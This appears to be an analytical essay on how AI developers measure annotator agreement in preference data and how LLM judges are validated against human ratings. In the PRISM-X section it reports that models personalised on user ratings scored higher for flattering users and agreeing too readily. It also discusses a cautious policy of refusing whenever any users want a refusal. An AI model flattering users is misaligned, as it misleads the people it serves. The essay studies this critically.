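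A 2026 article from 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a writer whom the data company Mercor hired after an AI system interviewed her. Mercor also required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. For her first project, she wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Managers called the company that wanted the data "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. The article names OpenAI and Anthropic as past or present customers of Mercor, but does not link either to her project.

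The work has also moved towards people with professional skills. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes a reporter who has worked for Meta. Specialists can judge answers that ordinary crowd workers could not, but a degree or a convincing interview is not evidence that two specialists would choose the same answer.

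High agreement may also be harder to interpret than it was in 2022. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report that OpenAI uses human trainers to test and improve its results, under a headline saying that they "cheated with AI". If two labellers ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they will usually agree, so a test of agreement would favour them over labellers who judge for themselves.

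## Filtering preference data by agreement, and whose preferences remain

When only one labeller compares each pair of answers, a company can test the labeller but can't check whether other people would make the same judgment. By 2024 some developers were paying three or more people to judge the same answers, so they could also discard individual ratings or whole items when people disagreed. The chip maker Nvidia described its procedure in enough detail to show how such filtering affects an agreement score.

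### The HelpSteer2 filter

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, hired about 1,000 American annotators through Scale AI to rate two answers to each prompt. The annotators scored every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. The filter worked as follows:

1. Three people rate each answer.
2. If their helpfulness scores differ by more than two points, two more people rate it.
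3. The researchers keep the three ratings that are closest to each other.
4. Scale AI reviews the ratings and removes those from annotators it considers untrusted or who consistently disagree with others.
5. The researchers drop a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer still differ by more than two points.

The last step removed about 10% of the samples, which left 10,681 prompts. All the checks together removed about half of the individual ratings. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa that squares the size of each disagreement, so a pair of ratings of 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as a pair of 0 and 1.

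| Quality | Initial ratings | After steps 1 to 4 and clearer guidelines | After step 5 | Change from step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | +0.041 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | +0.012 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | +0.011 |

Step 5 selected prompts by their helpfulness scores. This raised agreement on helpfulness and on correctness, which is closely correlated with helpfulness, but hardly changed agreement on complexity or verbosity. The remaining prompts were therefore not much easier to judge in general.

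### What random ratings would score

The same filter would make guesses look reliable. Suppose annotators ignore the answers and pick scores from 0 to 4 at random. Weighted kappa, like alpha, compares observed with expected disagreement, measured here as the average squared difference between two scores. For random scores both are 4, so kappa is 0. If the researchers keep only the answers whose three random scores lie within two points of each other, observed disagreement falls to 1.54 and expected disagreement to 3.08, so kappa rises to 0.50. If they instead recruit two more people whenever the first three scores are too far apart, and keep the closest three of the five, kappa reaches about 0.67, the lower cut-off from the television study. This second method never drops an answer, because any five scores on this scale include three that lie within two points of each other.

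The real annotators had an initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness, and only about a fifth of the samples needed extra annotators, compared with nearly half if the scores were random. Clearer guidelines and the removal of careless work probably account for some of the later rise, but the published figures do not separate those improvements from the effect of selection. A new group of annotators would probably have a kappa well below 0.791.

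The filter can also turn a sharp split into perfect agreement. If five people score an answer 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, the three closest scores are identical. The answer stays in the dataset as an excellent one, with no sign that two of the five people found it useless.

The best argument for the filter is that the filtered dataset, HelpSteer2, worked as training data. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model on several datasets and tested whether it could pick the better of two answers. It scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's early preference data. But the datasets differ in their prompts, answers and rating formats too, so this comparison does not show how much the filter contributed.

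### From ratings to comparisons

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, applied a similar filter to direct comparisons. Annotators chose a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call them equally good, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings.

The initial kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three closest choices for each comparison, and dropping comparisons where those three still differed by more than two points, raised it to 0.843. The researchers then excluded another 22% of comparisons because the average choice rounded to zero, as when two people slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second. This raised kappa to 0.878. Together, these steps removed about three in ten comparisons, including many on which people had mild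 and opposite preferences.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *HelpSteer3-Preference* to 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions, including professional programmers and people with science degrees. They reported a kappa of 0.890 and credited it partly to the filtering. They thought that if a comparison failed the filter, it was probably "overly subjective" or annotators had missed something important.

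A more international group of annotators does not guarantee a wider range of preferences in the data. If people from two countries consistently prefer opposite answers, this filter will either drop the comparison or keep one side. The kappa also depends on how strongly annotators state their preferences. It was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for multilingual ones, although the typical gap between two annotators works out to about the same number of points in both groups. The multilingual annotators came from a different company and chose milder options more often.

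### Why people preferred different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), including three of the HelpSteer2 researchers, restored the discarded HelpSteer2 ratings in *Diverging Preferences*. They inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between the helpfulness scores that person gave the two answers. With all the ratings included, kappa was 0.389, and annotators preferred opposite answers in 24% of comparisons, leaving out cases where every preference was slight. In MultiPref, another dataset, kappa was 0.268 and 39% of comparisons were split in this way.

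Three of the researchers then examined 50 split comparisons from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A comparison could have more than one.

| Likely cause | Example | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 44% | 38% |
| Format | A numbered list or sections with headings | 32% | 20% |
| Errors | A false statement that some annotators may have missed | 24% | 14% |
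| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 22% | 20% |
| Taste | A recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 22% | 14% |
| Technical depth | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | A flat refusal or one that corrects the user's assumption | 0% | 20% |

Most of these causes of disagreement are reasonable grounds for wanting different answers. The errors are the clearest case for filtering, since overlooking a false statement is not a difference in taste. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators, and their own agreement was modest (alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2). Their analysis shows that people had plausible reasons to disagree, but not that each annotator would make the same choice again.

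Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models treat split comparisons differently. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most called it a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, nearly as large as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's rating did not fix this.

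Their alternative gives each answer a mean score and a variance. Suppose the average person scores answer A 0.4 points above answer B, and a difference of at least 1.5 points counts as a strong preference. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 1% of people strongly prefer A and almost nobody strongly prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, about 29% strongly prefer A and 17% strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model cannot distinguish these two cases.

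The new models predicted individual preferences about as well as ordinary reward models did, but were better at detecting disagreement. Given two comparisons, one of which had strongly split annotators, they identified the split one 58% to 65% of the time. Ordinary reward models did so 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A developer who relied on the new models would still miss many disputes.

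### Ratings without a preference behind them

Some disagreement may come from people who have no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when a survey repeated a political question months later. They seemed to answer without having an opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who rate AI answers often do the same.

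Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking example comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which people rated chatbot answers on a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100. One participant greeted chatbots with "Hello" three times and scored the same cheerful reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", with no real preference behind them, and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot.

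These proportions describe only the inconsistent ratings, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are. PRISM participants also saw up to four answers side by side, and they might rate a greeting 100 beside poor alternatives and much lower beside better ones.

To test the consequences of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm, and called an annotator inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme compared with random groups of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five people, first from all the annotators and then from only the more consistent half or only the less consistent half, and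 took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful.

They report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points. Their appendix suggests smaller effects. Using only the more consistent half of annotators reversed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, 17 reversals is 11% of them, and the two counts together are almost 19%. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' mean ratings, so removing one half would move the overall mean by about half as much.

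The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. An annotator who scores five prompts about privacy 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in line with how dangerous they are, looks less consistent than one who scores them all 90, despite having judged them more carefully. This may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators can change a safety verdict, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the effect on reward models is untested.

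Their proposal to show annotators some items twice is more convincing. Repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. HelpSteer2's reviewers removed people who often disagreed with others. This test instead identifies people who contradict themselves, so someone with an unusual but consistent view would pass.

There is also evidence that people's broader preferences are stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though this figure may overstate stability because it is easy to agree with one's own words. When the same people scored and ranked four models in one sitting, their scores and rankings gave the same favourite only 69% of the time. A person can have settled general preferences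 and still be unsure which of several similar answers is best.

### When several answers are acceptable

An annotator may also make an arbitrary choice because both answers are good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, without requiring them to choose a winner. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

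For 79% of prompts, at least two answers each had support from at least two of the three people. Selecting one winner would have discarded the others. Chua and colleagues infer that forcing people to choose, as is usual, can make them appear to agree on a single best answer.

However, the 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. The figure therefore shows that participants were willing to accept more than one answer, but not that they agreed on which ones. Their written reasons are better evidence. In a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, a majority accepted both practical advice and an answer that weighed moral principles against career obligations.

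Inconsistent annotators may still have genuine opinions, which complicates the case for removing them. Someone who likes both answers but has to choose one may choose differently next time. Their opinion is that both are fine, but the form has no place to record it. Adding a "both are acceptable" option would be a better remedy than excluding the annotator.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to preserve differences between people. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, and many chose controversial subjects. The researchers gave them no rules about what a good answer was and linked every rating to a profile of the person's background and values. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

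PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset contains little direct evidence of how two people would judge the same pair of answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides such evidence with a dataset called Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The full dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers, mostly at Meta, checked quality with training, attention tests and audits of people's written explanations.

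They also found that disagreement can disappear before anyone rates an answer. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would prefer a reply that mentions faith and others a secular one, but annotators cannot express that difference if every candidate reply is secular. In a survey of 15,000 people, the English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. When models wrote four answers in the usual way, about 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised that to 60%.

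Length and format may have caused so much of the disagreement in HelpSteer2 partly because the candidate responses were otherwise similar, and people can only disagree about features that differ. More varied responses would probably reveal deeper disagreements and lower the agreement score, so a project that needs a high kappa has a reason to avoid such responses.

### Training on different people's preferences

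In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts, then trained separate models on the ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', but the differences were only about three to five percentage points. Agreement within each group was low, with alphas from 0.33 to 0.44, so a model trained on one group's ratings does not represent a view its members share.

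The way the researchers combined ratings made a larger difference.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The bottom row is weak evidence for that, because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers, which left very little training data. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, and much better than using one person's rating. We would expect this if much of the disagreement were random error, which averaging reduces. The results are a good argument against discarding contested answers, but they do not show that models learned minority views.

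*PRISM-X* tested whether people prefer a model that has learned from their own ratings. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's PRISM ratings. They trained another on the same ratings but also gave it a short learned code for each person, which it reads before the prompt. Without knowing which model was which, the returning participants compared these two with a standard model and with models given a written description of the participant.

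| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the standard model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group. The personal code added about 1.5 points, perhaps because the typical PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons.

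Both trained models also scored higher for flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and for behaving like a friend, by 0.6 points. People rewarded both behaviors. They also liked longer answers, and the advantage of pooled training shrank considerably once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length. A model that gives each person what they rate highly may therefore tell them what they want to hear, which could harm them over time.

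### Which answer the product gives

A common objection to all these methods is that an assistant still has to give an answer. Chua and colleagues concede that a method can model many preferences and still select one answer. How serious this is depends on the kind of disagreement. People who differ over length or format can each get what they want, and an answer about Malaysia's independence can include both dates. When a request is unclear, the assistant can ask what the user meant, although this will annoy people who thought their meaning was obvious.

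Dangerous requests are harder, because an assistant that refuses only users who would want a refusal provides little protection. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues describe one possible policy of refusing whenever any users think the model should. This is cautious, but it gives the strictest users a veto over everyone else. A company can choose a different rule, and records of who disagreed would help outsiders see whom it had overruled.

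Personalised models also require a choice about whose preferences to use. The model in *PRISM-X* uses a generic code for people who have supplied no ratings, so its answers to a new user reflect the preferences of the people who took part in training.

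## Agreement with humans as the test for AI judges

Collecting preferences from people is slow and expensive, so researchers began asking language models to do some of the work. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) cites studies from 2023 in which ChatGPT labelled texts at least as well as crowd workers. A large language model (LLM) that compares or scores other models' answers is called an LLM judge. As *FairJudge* (2026) notes, researchers use such judges both to evaluate AI systems and to supply preferences for training them. To test whether a judge's verdicts were good enough, researchers usually measured its agreement with people.

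### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench experts

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known evidence in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people each compared answers in pairs. The people were mostly graduate students, and the researchers counted them as experts. The table gives the results for the opening questions. The kappas assume that each possible verdict is equally likely by chance.

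| Verdicts compared | Agreement with ties | Kappa | Agreement without ties | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert | 66% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Two experts | 63% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.62 |

If ties were excluded, GPT-4 would have met the television researchers' minimum of 0.67, but the experts would not have. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had reached "the same level of agreement between humans" and was a promising alternative to human evaluation. That month the same group added GPT-4's MT-Bench grades to its public ranking of chatbots, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) cited the paper as validation of those grades.

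GPT-4's four-point lead could be due to chance. The figures without ties come from 859 and 479 votes, so the difference has a margin of error of about four points even if all the votes were independent.

The comparison also favours any judge that sides with the majority. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A matches two people out of three. With ties excluded, individual experts matched the experts' majority vote 90% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 85%. The 90% is inflated because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, as in SNLI, but the two results show that GPT-4's lead depends on the choice of human baseline.

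### What the 85% leaves out

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie if its verdict changed with the order, so the 85% excludes those cases. Such changes were common when the answers were similar. When GPT-3.5 had written both answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Most of its other verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

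Excluding ties can make an inconsistent judge look almost as good as a consistent one. Zheng and colleagues also tested three judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models.

| Judge | Agreement with visitors, with ties | Without ties | Votes left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

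Claude v1 was consistent on only 24% of the similar answers, yet when ties were left out, its agreement with humans was within three points of GPT-4's. Leaving out ties is reasonable for someone who will also ignore a judge's inconsistent verdicts in practice, but misleading for someone who plans to ask the judge once and use its answer.

The 85% also depends on which models wrote the answers. GPT-4's agreement with the experts rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. As in Artstein's problem of the elephants and mice, a judge can score well overall by telling good chatbots from bad ones, but developers often need to choose between two good ones.

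Zheng and colleagues also tested for particular weaknesses. To check whether judges preferred longer answers, they padded the lists in 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists' own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. On mathematics, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In one example, it endorsed a total of $295 for a book purchase, although it found the correct total of $280 when given only the question. Failures fell to three in 20 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem first and then showed it that solution as a reference. These judges are long out of date, but a newer judge's agreement rate could conceal the same kinds of error.

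Even a small share of errors can make a judge rank assistants wrongly if those errors all favour the same kind of answer. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that people and the judge make independent mistakes. If experts agree with each other 81% of the time, each is right about 89% of the time, and a judge that agrees with them 85% of the time is right about 94% of the time. Suppose also that two equally good assistants answer 1,000 questions, and each gives the better answer to 500. The experts' mistakes fall evenly on both sides, so each assistant still wins about half the comparisons. If all of the judge's mistakes favour the wordier assistant, that assistant wins about 555. The judge is more accurate than the experts on individual questions but wrongly ranks one assistant above the other, and asking more questions will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

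### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, objected that researchers had no agreed rule for deciding when a model could replace people. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label the same sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether that person or the model matches more of the remaining people.
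3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. A draw counts for both.
4. The model beats the person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

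The suggested allowance is 0.2 for comparisons with experts, 0.15 with trained annotators and 0.1 with crowd workers. This choice can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 items the model does better on 20, the person does better on 25, and they draw on 55. Draws count for both, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.80. The model beats the person with an allowance of 0.2 but not with 0.1, so the same record could justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. Calderon and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that experts cost more, and they accept any value a researcher can reasonably justify. When they varied the allowance for four models, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05.

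Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed, in some cases only after seeing a few labelled examples. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset that had helped to establish the practice. A model fails unless the data provide positive evidence that it is good enough, and the test used only 120 items from MT-Bench, with about two expert labels each. The result therefore doesn't show that the models judged MT-Bench worse than the experts did. Zheng and colleagues had compared two percentages without requiring positive evidence.

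The test shares an old weakness of raw agreement when one label is much more common than the others. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the source. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave the top score would pass, because it would tie with the experts on nearly every item. They suggest giving rare labels more weight.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a successor for datasets in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates alpha. With three labels, a model passes if the replacement lowers alpha by no more than a tenth of the gap between the human alpha and 1. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. Results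 depended more on the dataset than on the model, so a model's success on one task is poor evidence that it will succeed on another.

Both tests check whether a model is as good as the available people, not whether the labels are good. On Flickr8k, a set of image descriptions, human alpha was 0.87 and the best mixed panel reached 0.85, but the models failed because the permitted loss was only about 0.013. On the DICES chatbot conversations, four models passed although human alpha was only 0.20. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2, partly because in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. They call 0.2 "fair" agreement, a word also used in Landis and Koch's scale. Content analysts would have discarded data at that level, but the test still allows a model to take over the annotation.

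### Human agreement becomes a stopping score

Kim and colleagues used human agreement to set a target for model annotators. They asked models to mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in biomedical abstracts, using guidelines written for people. A model labelled ten abstracts, and the researchers compared its labels with the gold labels. If agreement was too low, the model examined its most common type of mistake, wrote a rule to prevent it and revised the guidelines. The process stopped when agreement reached 0.9 or a revision brought no improvement. This resembles the OntoNotes procedure for word senses, except that the gold labels stayed fixed and only the guidelines changed.

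Kim and colleagues based the 0.9 threshold on published agreement between human annotators on the same datasets, which was about 87% for diseases in two of them, 96% for chemicals and 97% for a wider range of entities. They called 0.9 conservative, although it is higher than two of the four figures. They also said it was only a stopping rule, not a claim to match human quality.

Another difference is that the human figures measure how often two people matched each other, while the model's score measures how well it matches the finished gold labels. If two people agree 87.5% of the time, and only when both are right, each matches the gold labels about 94% of the time. On that assumption, a model could score 0.9 on diseases, above the published human agreement, and still be less accurate than a typical annotator.

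On 100 new abstracts per dataset, scores after revision ranged from 0.54 to 0.86, so these models did not reach the target. Providing the original guidelines helped much more than revising them. GPT-5's score on one disease dataset rose from 0.46 to 0.73 with the guidelines and to 0.76 after revision. With one new rule, the model found most of the conditions it had missed in the ten practice abstracts, but it also marked "copper accumulation" as a disease when the gold labels did not.

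### When matching people is good enough

The case for replacing people with AI judges is strongest when each item has a right answer and people's errors are random. A judge that predicts the annotators' shared answer well is then probably accurate, as long as its own errors are also random. Omar and colleagues checked this on photographs whose correct labels were known. Human annotators were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

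The inference fails when people's disagreements come from different values. In the earlier example, where 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a tactful one, two random people agree 52% of the time. A judge that always prefers the blunt answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, because it always sides with the majority. Labels from people would record the 60–40 split, but a reward model trained on the judge's labels would be trained as if everyone preferred bluntness.

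The alternative annotator test has the same bias. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with categories, the ideal judge under this test always predicts the majority vote. In the earlier example of ten annotators and 100 comments, such a judge would beat or tie with every annotator, including the two from the targeted group, even though it would label as not hateful all 30 remarks that those two considered hateful. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to minority annotators or to particular labels, but a researcher has to choose to do so.

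Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in DICES by repeating their test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and ethnicity. Of the four models that had passed with everyone's labels, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latino raters. All three failures rest on the same people's ratings, so they are not independent evidence. Aroyo and colleagues had also found that Latino raters agreed with each other more than other ethnic groups did, which makes the permitted loss smaller. Even so, a developer who ran only the overall test would have had no warning that these judges might represent Latino raters poorly.

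Matching people is also the wrong goal when the judge knows something they don't. If people's mistakes are independent, a better-informed judge still scores well on agreement. Two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items, and a perfect judge matches each of them on 80%. The test fails when people share mistakes, as when Anthropic's crowd workers preferred answers with broken web addresses. If 80% of annotators fall for an invented source, two annotators again agree 68% of the time, but a judge that checks the link matches only 20% of annotators while one that is also fooled matches 80%, so an agreement test would reject the better judge. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with people.

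Researchers nevertheless often treat people's votes as the correct answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) used Chatbot Arena votes as ground truth for comparing judges. *JudgeBench* (2024) instead used pairs of answers in which one was objectively correct and the other was not. A judge built on GPT-4o scored 57% overall, while guessing would score 50%. Newer models should do much better, but the result shows that a judge that can pick the answers people like may still be unable to pick the correct ones.

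It can be hard to tell whether an AI judge that disagrees with people is better informed. When an MT-Bench expert disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. Some had probably overlooked a mistake in an answer, but others may have been swayed by a fluent argument. A researcher can settle a disagreement about a mathematics problem or a broken link by checking the answer, but there is no such check for questions of taste or values, where the researcher still has to decide whose judgement the model should reproduce.
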